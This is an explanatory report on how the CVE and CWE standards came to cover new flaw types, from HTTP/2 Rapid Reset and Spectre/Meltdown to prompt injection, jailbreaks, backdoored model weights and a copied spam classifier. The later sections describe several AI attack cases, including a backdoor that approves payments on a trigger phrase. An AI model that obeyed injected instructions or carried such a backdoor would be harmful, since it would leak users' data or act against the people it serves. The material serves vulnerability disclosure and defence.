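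HTTP/2 is a specification that browsers and websites use to exchange data. A browser can send many requests over one connection and cancel any of them, and servers limit how many can be open at a time. In 2023 attackers began sending requests and cancelling them immediately. The cancelled requests no longer counted towards the limit, but the server had already started work on them. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon announced the technique together on 10 October, under the name Rapid Reset, and Google reported a peak of 398 million requests per second. A CNA would not usually treat a plain flood of traffic as a vulnerability, but here the specification let attackers get around a limit meant to protect the server.

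Under rule 4.2.14, if there is a secure way to use the specification, CNAs must assign each known vulnerable product its own identifier, since its maker could have avoided the flaw. If there is no secure way, they must assign only one. If they are unsure, they should assign separate identifiers.

Rapid Reset received one identifier for the protocol, CVE-2023-44487, before the present wording took effect. It was not obvious that the flaw should have a single identifier. Makers could protect their servers by counting cancelled requests and closing abusive connections, so one could argue that a secure way to implement the protocol existed. The developers of the programming language Go published a separate record, CVE-2023-39325, for the flaw in their own HTTP/2 code. A shared identifier helps people recognise that many warnings concern the same attack, but customers still have to consult the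 maker's advisory to learn whether a particular server has the flaw.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, people began recording a new kind of flaw before agreeing on a general definition. The Board's provisional numbers allowed this in 1999, and the current rules have a similar effect. Under these rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem. If a consensus develops, the CVE Program must consider whether to update its rules.

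How quickly a new kind of flaw entered the standards depended on more than its severity. SQL injection was dangerous in 1998, but it got a CWE entry only after the makers of code-scanning tools needed a finer classification. CVE began because MITRE wanted its own tools to work together. Opposition usually came from companies that would have had to change something, and it weakened when taking part required little of them.

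Each successful record also had a definite subject, such as a forum program, a default setting, an algorithm or a protocol. The flaw did not need a complete fix, because CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not one exists, and the MD5 record was useful mainly as a reason to stop relying on the algorithm. Prompt injection in a particular product has a fairly definite subject, much more so than a jailbreak that works on some attempts against several unrelated models.

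These precedents may make the process look easier than it is, because they include only kinds of flaw that the programme eventually accepted. Those it never accepted are harder to find because they have no number.

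## How did hardware flaws enter the standards?

Hardware flaws were awkward for a system built around software patches, because chipmakers cannot change the circuits in processors they have already sold. The best-known of these flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in January 2018 and affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs ran most of the world's computers and phones.

### Reading secrets from discarded work

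A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. To avoid waiting, it guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues as though the extra work never happened.

But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The processor does not remove what a wrong guess put there, so anyone who can time later requests can work out which data it loaded.

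MITRE's *CWE-1420*, the main CWE entry for this type of flaw, gives a short example in which a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. An attacker requests valid positions many times, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests a position far beyond the end of the list. The processor reads that position before the check finishes and finds, say, the number 65, which is part of somebody's password. The program's next instruction uses that number to pick an entry from a second list, so the processor loads entry 65 into the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards the results of both steps, but entry 65 is still in the cache. It now loads faster than the other entries, so the attacker can learn the number by timing them. Repeating this reveals the memory piece by piece.

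This is one of the two original variants of Spectre. In the other, the attacker influences the processor's prediction of where the program will go next. Meltdown, found in Intel processors, relied on the chip fetching data from protected memory before it finished checking whether the program had permission.

*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), given to the US Senate, states that researchers had discussed such problems as early as 1995. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that had spent 30 years helping people who find flaws coordinate disclosure with the makers of the affected products. The risk was greatest for cloud providers, because unrelated customers may run programs on the same machine. A malicious website could also attack a visitor's browser.

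### A secret among a few companies

Project Zero, a security research team at Google, told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. According to MacRumors (2018), it gave them 90 days to fix the flaws before it published. It later extended the deadline, and the companies agreed to say nothing until 9 January 2018, an arrangement known as an embargo.

Most of the repairs required changes to both operating systems and microcode, the low-level software that controls the processor, so Microsoft and Apple had to take part along with the three chipmakers. The big cloud companies also had enormous numbers of machines to update.

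The companies announced the flaws on 3 January, six days earlier than planned, after press reports at the start of the month. Linux developers discuss their changes in public, and outsiders had noticed unusually urgent work on how the system protected its memory. Manion dated the first public information to November 2017 and thought such a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size.

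*Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018) reports that US-CERT, the US government's response team, heard from Intel only on 3 January. The similarly named CERT/CC, Manion's centre, had no role in the coordination before the announcement. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone using the flaws in an attack. Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* adds that Intel had consulted the CERT guide to disclosure, which Manion's team had written. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had left the decision about telling governments to the chipmakers.

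Senators objected at a hearing in July 2018, where Bill Nelson complained that Intel had told its customers, including Chinese ones, months before it told the US government (Bay News 9, 2018). Intel had some reason to keep the group small, since every additional organisation could leak the secret. Companies also told Manion's community that it would be unfair to warn one government and not another, and governments can be both customers and regulators.

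Manion did not dismiss these concerns and called the process "reasonably successful", but he thought the companies had put too much weight on secrecy. CERT/CC normally notifies more people, and he knew of only a few resulting leaks in tens of thousands of cases. He suggested that the companies could at least have warned the US government sooner. A few days' warning would not have been enough, because the disclosure happened six days ahead of schedule. Microsoft's programme for qualified governments, for example, gives five days' notice.

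The House Energy and Commerce Committee had started its own inquiry in January 2018 with letters to Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. In its *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018), the committee praised the companies for using coordinated disclosure but worried that the embargo had put other affected companies at a disadvantage. Operators of critical infrastructure often need weeks or months to test a patch, but they got hours or days. In a letter to CERT/CC, the House and Senate committees also criticised companies for confusing "available" patches with "applied" ones, which could make users think they were already protected.

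The House committee's white paper that October recommended that Congress clarify the law on coordinated disclosure and encourage more organisations to adopt the practice. Neither recommendation would have created a duty to warn the government. Manion told the senators that disclosure between one finder and one company was "largely a solved problem", while disclosure among many companies "remains unsolved". With Spectre and Meltdown, several makers each had to repair their own products, and some repairs had to pass through many other companies before they reached users.

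### Medium scores and partial repairs

The CVE Program had no trouble assigning identifiers to the flaws. It published three records on 4 January 2018, one for each known variant. Each Spectre identifier covered products from all three chipmakers, much as a single identifier later covered the Rapid Reset flaw in many web servers.

| Flaw | Identifier | Makers | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
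| Spectre, variant 1 | CVE-2017-5753 | Intel, AMD, Arm | 5.6 (medium) | 4.7 |
| Spectre, variant 2 | CVE-2017-5715 | Intel, AMD, Arm | 5.6 (medium) | 1.9 (low) |
| Meltdown | CVE-2017-5754 | Intel | 5.6 (medium) | 4.7 |

These scores are surprisingly low for flaws that alarmed two committees of Congress. OSV's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018) lists the properties behind the first score. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, the attack is complicated, and it reveals data without changing or disabling anything. CVSS also has no property for the number of machines affected, so a flaw in one obscure chip would score 5.6 if it had the same properties.

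The medium scores may still have been fair for most users. Manion thought public attention had arguably exceeded the actual risk, and that many individuals would gain little security from the updates. But for companies that rent out shared computers, the flaws undermined the separation between customers. GCVE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), a copy of the current record, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". This is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because an attack that only reads memory leaves little for investigators to find. A witness at the Senate hearing made a similar point, according to MeriTalk.

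The first repairs caused new problems. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and some AMD machines would not start after a Windows update. A faulty Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read the operating system's protected memory and take complete control of the computer, which made it more dangerous than Meltdown itself. Even correct updates slowed busy servers, and some companies may have had to buy more machines to do the same work. Manion advised operators of industrial control systems not to install anything without significant testing.

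He also expected that most of the flaws would need newly designed processors to fix them fully. Until then, system makers had to choose among partial defences, several of which MITRE rates in CWE-1420. Running untrusted programs in separate memory spaces is highly effective against one program spying on another inside the same application. Special instructions can make the processor stop and wait, but using them everywhere would make it very slow. Blocking one of the places where discarded work leaves traces has only a limited effect, because there are others.

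Researchers therefore kept finding new variants, with three more appearing by July 2018. Linux can list the known flaws of the processor it is running on, and MITRE's example of such a list has twelve names, starting with Meltdown and the two Spectre variants. Later flaws have their own identifiers, often for one maker's products. CVE-2024-28956, for instance, affects only some Intel processors, and Mondoo's *CVE-2024-28956* lists its CVSS 4.0 score as 5.7.

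### Hardware in the CWE

Deciding what type of mistake had caused the flaws was harder than numbering them. On 31 January 2018, in a note archived in MITRE's *News & Events* (2018), the CWE team wrote that Spectre and Meltdown were "technically attacks". The team traced the underlying weakness to the processor running instructions in a different order from the one the programmer wrote. The CWE already had an entry for cases where a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, removes a security check to make the program faster, and the team proposed an equivalent for processors. It did not regard the difference in timing as a weakness, since caches are supposed to make some requests faster.

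MITRE published the new entry, CWE-1037, on 29 March 2018, less than three months after the disclosure. SQL injection took more than seven years to get an entry, although the CWE list did not exist for most of that time. But the new entry was a poor fit for chip designers. MITRE's *CWE-1037* defines the weakness as a processor removing or changing a protection that a developer built into software. MITRE placed the entry among software development weaknesses, where it remains. In 2022 MITRE added a notice that hardware specialists were reviewing the entry and might change it significantly in the next version. The notice was still on the page in October 2026.

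Meanwhile, MITRE built a part of the CWE specifically for hardware, called the hardware view. According to CVE Find's *CWE-1194* (2019), the view's entry dates from 27 December 2019, and CWE 4.0 followed in February 2020. MITRE's *CWE View* for hardware arranges weaknesses by concepts that chip designers work with, such as manufacturing, secure start-up and the separation of privileges. Some of the view's entries have no close counterpart in ordinary software, such as those for permanent start-up code that nobody can patch and for secret unlocking credentials that the companies making a chip share too widely.

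The Hardware CWE Special Interest Group, whose members come from chip companies, security firms, universities and government, advises on the hardware entries in the CWE list. In September 2023 Scott Constable of Intel submitted a proposal for the entry that became CWE-1420. A working group with members from Intel, AMD, Arm and the security companies Cycuity and Riscure reviewed it, and MITRE released it in February 2024 along with three narrower entries. CWE-1421 covers data that leaks through parts of a processor that programs share. CWE-1422 covers cases where the processor passes the wrong data to an instruction. CWE-1423 covers cases where one program can influence the guesses the processor makes while running another.

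Getting from the first entry to this more useful set took six years, partly because later variants showed how many ways there were to cause the same kind of leak. Old records did not automatically get the new labels. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-5754* (2018) labels Meltdown CWE-200, a very general type for leaked information. The GCVE copy of the record for Spectre's first variant uses CWE-203, for observable differences such as timing, which MITRE's team had said were not the weakness. A search for only the specialised entries would miss both flaws.

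The working groups have continued to add hardware entries. In April 2025 they added CWE-1431, a weakness in cryptographic hardware. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, added CWE-1461 and let entries describe the development stages of hardware and AI in their own terms. CWE-1461 covers a mismatch between simulation and synthesis. Engineers write a chip design as code, test it in a simulator and then use a synthesis tool to turn it into a plan for real circuits. If the circuits behave differently from the simulation, a security check that passed its tests may not work in the finished chip. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), 26 people worked on the entry, including engineers from Intel, NXP and Siemens. They used AI to help draft parts of it, and experts reviewed and edited the text.

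### Choosing the most important hardware weaknesses

Hardware makers also needed to know which of these weaknesses deserved attention first. In 2021, the special interest group published a list of 12, based on its members' judgement. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) lists 11, chosen using both expert opinion and public vulnerability data.

The data alone would not have been enough to bring hardware flaws into the standards. The team collected 4,112 entries from CVE records, company advisories and research papers, using a language model to help pick out records that might concern hardware. The team rejected 3,034 because they described flaws in software, firmware or protocols, and 234 because they were duplicates. Another 350 involved hardware devices, but the team could not tell whether the hardware had caused the problem, and 16 more had too little detail. That left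 478 usable entries, about 12 per cent. Some of the hardware flaws had no suitable CWE entry, and the team marked these as "Gap".

MITRE blames the shortage of data on hardware flaws partly on chipmakers, which submit few CVE records and sometimes describe the causes only vaguely. A company may also fix a weakness before the chip goes on sale, leaving no public record. MITRE therefore asked members of the special interest group which weaknesses to include, and received 15 usable lists. In a second poll, 18 people rated the 36 leading candidates.

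Each candidate received two ranks, one from the experts' ratings and one from how often it appeared in the data. The team added the ranks and converted the sum to a score from 0 to 100, with 60 as the cut-off. To reach 60, a candidate's ranks had to add up to 30 or less. For example, a candidate ranked 5th by the experts and 25th in the data just qualified.

This method favours weaknesses that already have labelled records. Five that the experts rated highly did not appear in the data, so MITRE put them in a separate list. One, CWE-1431, was added in April 2025, after the team had downloaded its CVE data in February. The other four had been on the 2021 list. Such weaknesses may be missing because designers routinely catch them before release, or because they are too new or too hard for outsiders to recognise. The data don't show which explanation is right.

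CWE-1421 and CWE-1423 both made the main list in their first year of eligibility. MITRE created these labels only in 2024, so earlier records could hardly have carried them. The team's own labelling therefore mattered a good deal, as did the opinions of fewer than 20 people. The list is reasonable advice on what to check in a new design, but it does not measure how common each weakness is.

### Processors and AI models

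Spectre and Meltdown, like flaws in AI models, come from features that make the product valuable. A processor that never worked ahead would be safer but much slower, and an email assistant has to read messages from strangers. In both cases, companies depend heavily on defences around the flaw. Cloud providers can separate customers' programs, and the makers of AI agents can limit which tools the agents use.

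Companies that use someone else's processor or model inherit its problems. In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Updates List of Most Common Hardware Weaknesses* (2025), Liz James of the security company NCC Group said that engineers working on software above the hardware "may never" be able to fix some risks fully. A company that builds a customer service assistant on another company's model faces much the same problem. MITRE lists documentation as a highly effective measure for CWE-1420, because users who know how a processor behaves can plan around it. Clear documentation of a model's known weaknesses could help its users in the same way, although it would not stop an attack by itself.

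The comparison is weaker for testing. A processor usually behaves the same way from the same starting state, and its circuits do not change. Spectre attackers may have to repeat their timing measurements because of noise, but engineers can establish that a particular chip has the flaw, and Linux can then report it. A jailbreak that works only some of the time, on a model that its developer can replace overnight, is much harder to confirm.

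The security rules for processors are also clearer than those for AI models. Programs must not read other users' memory, so Meltdown was a vulnerability even though no chip had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Prompt injection can break an equally clear rule, but many jailbreaks break only the developer's policy on what the model should say, which varies between developers.

Finally, very few companies design the main processors. Google could start by notifying three of them, and engineers from those three could later agree on the wording of CWE-1420. A handful of companies also make the most capable AI models, but thousands of people adapt open models and publish the results, and no one has a full list of whom to notify. Processors also stay in use for many years, so an entry that took six years to write still described machines that people owned. By the time a similar group had agreed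 on an entry for a flaw in one generation of AI models, most users would probably have moved on to newer ones.

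## When does an AI flaw get a CVE identifier?

CVE has no separate rules for AI. A CNA applies the same test to a reported flaw in a chatbot as to one in a web server, and the current CNA Operational Rules (version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026) mention AI only once. Some AI flaws pass the test easily and others clearly fail it, but careful CNAs could disagree about several kinds.

### The test

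The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The rules do not specify whether a flaw has to satisfy both parts. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that reads the second part as a restatement of the first will look for data that an attacker could read, change or block. A CNA that reads it as an alternative can also count a flaw that only violates a security policy. The two readings rarely lead to different decisions for ordinary software, but they can for a chatbot whose developer forbids certain answers.

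Under rule 4.1.2, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not count a flaw as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, or some other violation of security policy. A chatbot's wrong or offensive answer would not normally qualify.

Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. No antivirus program recognises every virus, so a virus that gets past one does not prove that the program has a vulnerability. The CVE Program clarified this rule in August 2026. The rule matters for AI because many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection are filters or training that work most of the time.

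The CNA also has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. Under rule 4.1.9, it should consider whether they are "independently fixable", meaning someone could fix one without fixing the other. If it can't tell, it should assign a single identifier.

The CNA rules mention AI only in rule 4.2.3, under which CNAs must not use the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. A CNA therefore cannot refuse a report just because it concerns a model, but it can still refuse for a reason that applies to many AI flaws, such as the lack of a security impact.

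That rule is a "must not", but most of the others use only "should" or "may", so two CNAs can disagree about the same flaw without either breaking the rules.

### Five cases

Three of the five cases below already have identifiers. The other two are general types of flaw, and the last column gives the result the rules seem to favour.

| Case | Security impact | Imperfect-detection rule | Separate fix | Result |
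|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of a PyTorch model file | Yes, the attacker runs code | Exception applies | Yes | CVE-2025-32434 |
| Prompt injection that leaked a private GitLab issue | Yes, private text leaks | Probably not relevant | Yes | CVE-2024-3303 |
| Copied Proofpoint spam classifier | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | CVE-2019-20634, though a CNA might now refuse |
| Jailbreak that yields forbidden text | Usually none | Usually counts against | Unclear | Usually no identifier |
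| Backdoored weights | Yes, if the hidden behaviour affects security | Not relevant | Usually, by replacing the file | At the CNA's discretion |

PyTorch is a free library for building and running AI models. Its usual format for saved models can contain code, so its developers provided a setting, `weights_only=True`, that was supposed to make loading a stranger's file safe. In versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code on the user's computer even with this setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the problem.

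The security impact is obvious. The flaw was a specific mistake in the setting's implementation, so it falls under one of the exceptions to rule 4.1.6 even if the setting is considered a mitigation technique. One fix was enough, so there is one identifier, and products that contain the same PyTorch code share it.

A CNA might decide differently if the user had loaded the file with the setting off. PyTorch's documentation warned that doing so could run hidden code, and CNAs may decline to treat widely known and consistently well-documented defaults as vulnerabilities. The attacker would gain the same control of the computer either way, but PyTorch had presented loading the file with the setting on as safe.

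GitLab is a platform where software teams store code and discuss tasks, which it calls issues. According to the record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record, published in February 2025, lists three ranges of affected versions, the earliest starting at 16.0, and labels the flaw CWE-1427. GitLab had promised to keep the issue private, so the leak is a loss of confidentiality whether or not a language model was involved. GitLab also treated the flaw as a vulnerability, and under rule 4.1.1 other CNAs should accept a maker's decision that its product has one.

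CNAs are more likely to disagree after a repair. If a company removes its assistant's access to private issues, this kind of leak stops, but if it instead adds a filter for hostile instructions, somebody may get past the filter with new wording. One CNA might call that a bypass of imperfect detection and do nothing, while another might call it the result of an incomplete fix, for which rule 4.2.8 allows either a new identifier or continued use of the old one.

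Proofpoint sells a service that scores incoming emails and stops suspicious ones. It used to include the scores in each email's headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. The researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, then studied the copy to learn what would improve an email's score. The CVE record lists Proofpoint Email Protection as the affected product.

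Rule 4.1.6 counts against an identifier here, since every spam filter lets some spam through and spammers have always adjusted their wording. But Proofpoint was also revealing to outsiders how it had judged each email, and it could stop doing so without changing the classifier. A CNA could reasonably call that a specific vulnerability in the implementation. The impact is also debatable. The researchers' method did not give access to anyone's mailbox, although a malicious email that gets through can be the first step in a break-in. The CVE Program does not apply rule changes to existing records, so this one can stay regardless of what a CNA would decide now.

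**A jailbreak** is harder to classify. Suppose a user rewords a request and gets a chatbot to explain how to make something dangerous, which its developer had trained it to refuse. The user has not read anybody else's data, changed anything or stopped the service, so there is no vulnerability under the first part of the definition. Under the second part, the CNA would have to decide whether the developer's content rules are a security policy. A rule against swearing clearly isn't one, but a rule against writing malicious software might be, especially if the developer offers that ability only to vetted customers. In that case, the jailbreak gives an outsider something very like restricted access.

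Developers know that refusal training sometimes fails, so rule 4.1.6 usually counts against assigning an identifier as well. The exception for a specific vulnerability might cover a filter that checks only the first page of a long answer. It is less clear when refusal training becomes "fundamentally ineffective", because the rules set no threshold. An attack that succeeds on 3 per cent of attempts probably shows only that the training is imperfect, but one that works almost every time on every forbidden subject might show that it is fundamentally ineffective.

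The CNA would also struggle to count the vulnerabilities, because retraining a model against one jailbreak may or may not stop another. If it followed the advice to assign one identifier when in doubt, the record might mean little more than "people can jailbreak this model". Most CNAs would probably refuse to assign one. They should assign one if the same wording makes an assistant reveal another customer's documents, since that is a loss of confidentiality however the attacker achieved it.

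**Backdoored weights** can qualify for a CVE identifier under rule 4.1.8, which lets CNAs treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code, such as a computer virus, as a vulnerability. The rule would fit well if an intruder replaced a developer's published weights with a version that approves any payment request containing a certain phrase, because the harm is to integrity and users can replace the file with a clean copy. But the CNA doesn't have to assign an identifier, and could leave the matter to the site that hosts the file.

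Other backdoored models fit less well:

- If somebody trains a model with a backdoor from the start and publishes it under their own name, they have not modified anyone's product. The model may be closer to malicious code, if weights count as code at all.
- CNAs must not assign identifiers for vulnerabilities that somebody created deliberately for education or research. This probably excludes the altered GPT-J-6B that Mithril Security uploaded as a demonstration.
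- CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as a model that a bank trained only for its own use.

Thousands of people may also have adapted a backdoored model before anyone notices the backdoor. Products that share vulnerable code must share an identifier, and this rule would seem to cover exact copies of the weights. Adapted copies have slightly different weights, and some may no longer contain the backdoor. When CNAs are unsure whether products share the vulnerable code, they should assign different identifiers, so one act of tampering could lead to thousands of records.

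### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been working on more precise advice since 2024. That spring, people at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference, discussed AI at length, and a guest wrote up the discussion. The programme's Board discussed the draft in June and considered blog posts and a temporary working group, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). A couple of extra meetings then grew into a regular one. In August some members asked whether the Board should have seen a charter and voted first. According to later minutes from the CVE Program (2024), it should have, and the Board asked for a charter to vote on. Keller dates the group's formation to that month in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran.

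By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the programme's position. The Board favoured publishing a blog post first, to get comments and avoid surprising people with formal guidance, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The group was also running a survey on CVE assignment and trying to agree on AI terms, according to another set of the CVE Program's minutes (2025).

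The post appeared on 18 February 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes for the next day, the CWE list's AI working group had commented on it, and the CVE group was asking CNAs and other AI groups for their views. According to Keller, one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection generally should not get an identifier if it only gets past a detection method, but can get one if it leads to a familiar kind of security problem, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data. This conclusion follows rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 closely and gives the expected answer for GitLab.

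In April 2025 the Board also discussed adding AI-related tags to CVE records, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). With such tags, researchers would have had to guess much less when counting AI records. The August 2026 rules mention tags for hosted services, unsupported products and disputed records, but none for AI.

By October 2025 the working group had drafted a "playbook" for organisations that release products containing AI. It was meant to clarify when problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection should get CVE identifiers. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 1 October, the group thought most problems arose in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted the draft to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog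 post. They also liked the idea of publishing case studies on the CVE website, which might help CNAs more than another definition.

The rules issued in August 2026 do not list an AI playbook among the other documents that CNAs may need to consult. None of the listed changes is specifically about AI, although the clearer wording on imperfect detection affects it. The programme's July 2026 forum covered the use of AI to find software flaws and the extra work this causes, and the programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that find such flaws. CNAs therefore still have to decide AI cases mostly from general rules, with the working group's distinction as a guide.

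### Should a model have CVE records at all?

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI software and models, argues that models should almost never get CVE records. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the fact that a model is a file of numbers that other software has to load. It sorts proposed CVE records for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the surrounding software, so the record belongs to that software. Others describe tampered weights or data, which companies can handle by checking where files came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to models in general, such as memorising training data or misreading altered images.

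NVIDIA would ask two questions about a proposed CVE record. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property? And would an identifier help users find and fix a problem in this particular model, or would it only repeat that an attack works on all models? NVIDIA thinks the answers almost always rule out a record. For instance, if an attacker copies a model by asking it many questions, NVIDIA would blame the application for allowing too many questions or giving overly detailed answers. It compares this with SQL injection, where people blame the application that passes on unchecked text, not the database that runs it.

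NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. A backdoor planted during training is in a particular set of weights, and others can reproduce its effect, so a CVE record could tell users which file to avoid. Even then, it thinks checks on the origin of data and models are often the better remedy.

This position has considerable merit because a record is most useful when readers can act on it, and an application's maker can often limit the damage from a model's mistakes much faster than anyone can retrain the model. StackAware, an AI risk consultancy, raised a related objection in its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* after CISA suggested that AI engineers use something like the CVE system for model flaws. It argued that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI systems do not behave the same way every time. NVIDIA's position doesn't simply move blame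 to other companies, since its own Triton Inference Server, a program for running models, has had CVE records for ordinary bugs, as Keller notes.

Part of the argument against giving AI flaws CVE identifiers relies on conditions that are not in the rules. CNAs do not have to show that a flaw is unique to one product. When a shared specification cannot be used securely, they must assign it a single identifier, and Spectre's identifiers each covered processors from three companies. The fact that a model is working as designed does not rule out an identifier either. MD5 also worked as designed, and it has a CVE record because people could no longer rely on the result. Uncertain behaviour does not rule one out, since some ordinary software bugs appear only when two operations happen to overlap, and CNAs need only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists.

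The comparison with SQL injection also has limits, because a company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model has no equivalent of a parameterised query. Only the model's developer can make the model better at distinguishing instructions from data. If a published attack succeeded far more often against one model than against its rivals, a CVE record for that model would help customers decide whether to switch to another.

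NVIDIA's approach could also leave some flaws without a CVE record. NVIDIA holds the application responsible for failing to detect or limit hostile input, but under rule 4.1.6, getting past an imperfect detector does not normally count as a vulnerability in the application. If the model is only "performing inference as designed", a CNA could reject the report for both the model and the product around it. This could be serious if an altered image makes a car misread a road sign, though it would matter little for a rude answer.

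Records for applications can also hide a common cause. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a system for reporting AI flaws, says that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. If a hundred companies build assistants on one weak model, each might publish a separate record without mentioning the others. CNAs can explain such relationships in a record's description or references, but they don't have to. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, calls generally for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. It doesn't answer NVIDIA's narrower question of which product a record should name.

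Both sides could probably accept CVE records for applications that break their makers' promises, as GitLab's did, and for tampered model weights. They disagree about untampered models that attackers can reliably fool and that no application maker can fully protect.

### What AI developers agree to number

CNAs set their own scope with the CVE Program's approval, so developers' policies matter as much as the general test. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. Its *CVE assignment policy* (OpenAI, 2025) excludes what the company calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations (made-up answers) and policy bypasses. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels. It still calls them "vulnerabilities", which shows how far ordinary usage has moved from the CVE definition.

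Excluding jailbreaks probably fits the rules. OpenAI bases the exclusion on the kind of harm, which rule 4.2.3 allows, and most jailbreaks have no security impact in the sense of rule 4.1.2. But the exclusion could be too broad if it also covers policy bypasses that expose someone's data. OpenAI's policy does cover technical flaws that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to treat such a report as a technical flaw or an excluded jailbreak.

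OpenAI's treatment of hosted products is harder to reconcile with the rules. It generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as programs that customers install, but generally not to server-side issues. Rule 4.2.3 includes cloud technology among its examples, so CNAs cannot refuse an identifier only because a flaw is on a server. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves room for exceptions, and companies can argue that customers have nothing to install. However, CNAs should disclose flaws and assign identifiers when other people need to assess their own risk. Keller mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to leak personal data, and says that such cases typically get no identifier. The harm resembles that of the GitLab leak, but GitLab's customers could look up which versions were affected.

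Some other companies, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, have promised to assign CVE identifiers to critical flaws on their own servers. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its hosted AI assistant, that let an attacker obtain information through injected instructions. Another company with a similar flaw in its assistant could follow OpenAI's practice and publish no record, so the absence of a record is weak evidence that an assistant is safer.

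OpenAI's policy is narrower than the general rules in some other ways. It covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes, and it limits identifiers to exploitable, "important" security issues. Under the general rules, CNAs should normally assign an identifier whenever they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within their scope and expect it to become public, regardless of its importance. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products would have them assign identifiers to publicly disclosed flaws regardless of severity.

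Companies' bug bounty policies are a poor guide to their CVE policies, because a company can pay for a jailbreak report without publishing anything, or publish a record for a flaw that earned no bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* compared bounty and disclosure policies on points such as which AI flaws were eligible, what reasons companies gave for excluding others, and whether AI reports had their own severity ratings or prices. None of these determines whether a report leads to a public record.

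A developer's refusal can be overruled. Each CNA is supervised by an organisation called a Root. If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA has refused it, or has announced in advance that it won't number such flaws, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier. That CNA may be a "CNA of last resort", which handles cases no one else will take. A publicly known data leak in a hosted chatbot should therefore be able to get an identifier even if its developer prefers not to give it one. A Root would probably refuse a typical jailbreak too, on the same ground of security impact.

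This route is narrower for flaws that are still private. If the developer decides that there is no vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute process. OpenAI asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and then to agree on a time for disclosure. The August 2026 rules added some protection for finders by requiring CNAs to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would restrict the work needed to assign and publish it. A CNA that doesn't do so loses its right to decide first. But if everyone involved intends to keep a flaw secret, CNAs must not give it an identifier.

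## How does an AI weakness get into the CWE list?

A CVE record must state the type or cause of a flaw, and CNAs usually do so with a CWE number. The CWE had no number specifically for prompt injection until it added CWE-1427 in November 2024. The closest match had been command injection, a much older type whose definition does not mention language models. The history of CWE-1427 shows how a proposal becomes an entry.

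### The path of CWE-1427

Outsiders can propose weaknesses through the CWE's Content Development Repository. According to the CWE's history of its prompt injection entry, the user Manjesh24 sent in a proposal on 27 March 2023, and JosephTLucas sent in another on 22 August. The finished entry contains parts of both. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the formal submission on 21 June 2024. The CWE's AI Working Group then reviewed the draft over several meetings, and its contribution is dated 13 September. MITRE released the entry in CWE 4.16 on 19 November 2024, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* shows that the number of weaknesses rose by only one, from 939 to 940.

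The history lists who contributed and when, but not what they argued about, so the finished text is a better guide to the questions they had to settle.

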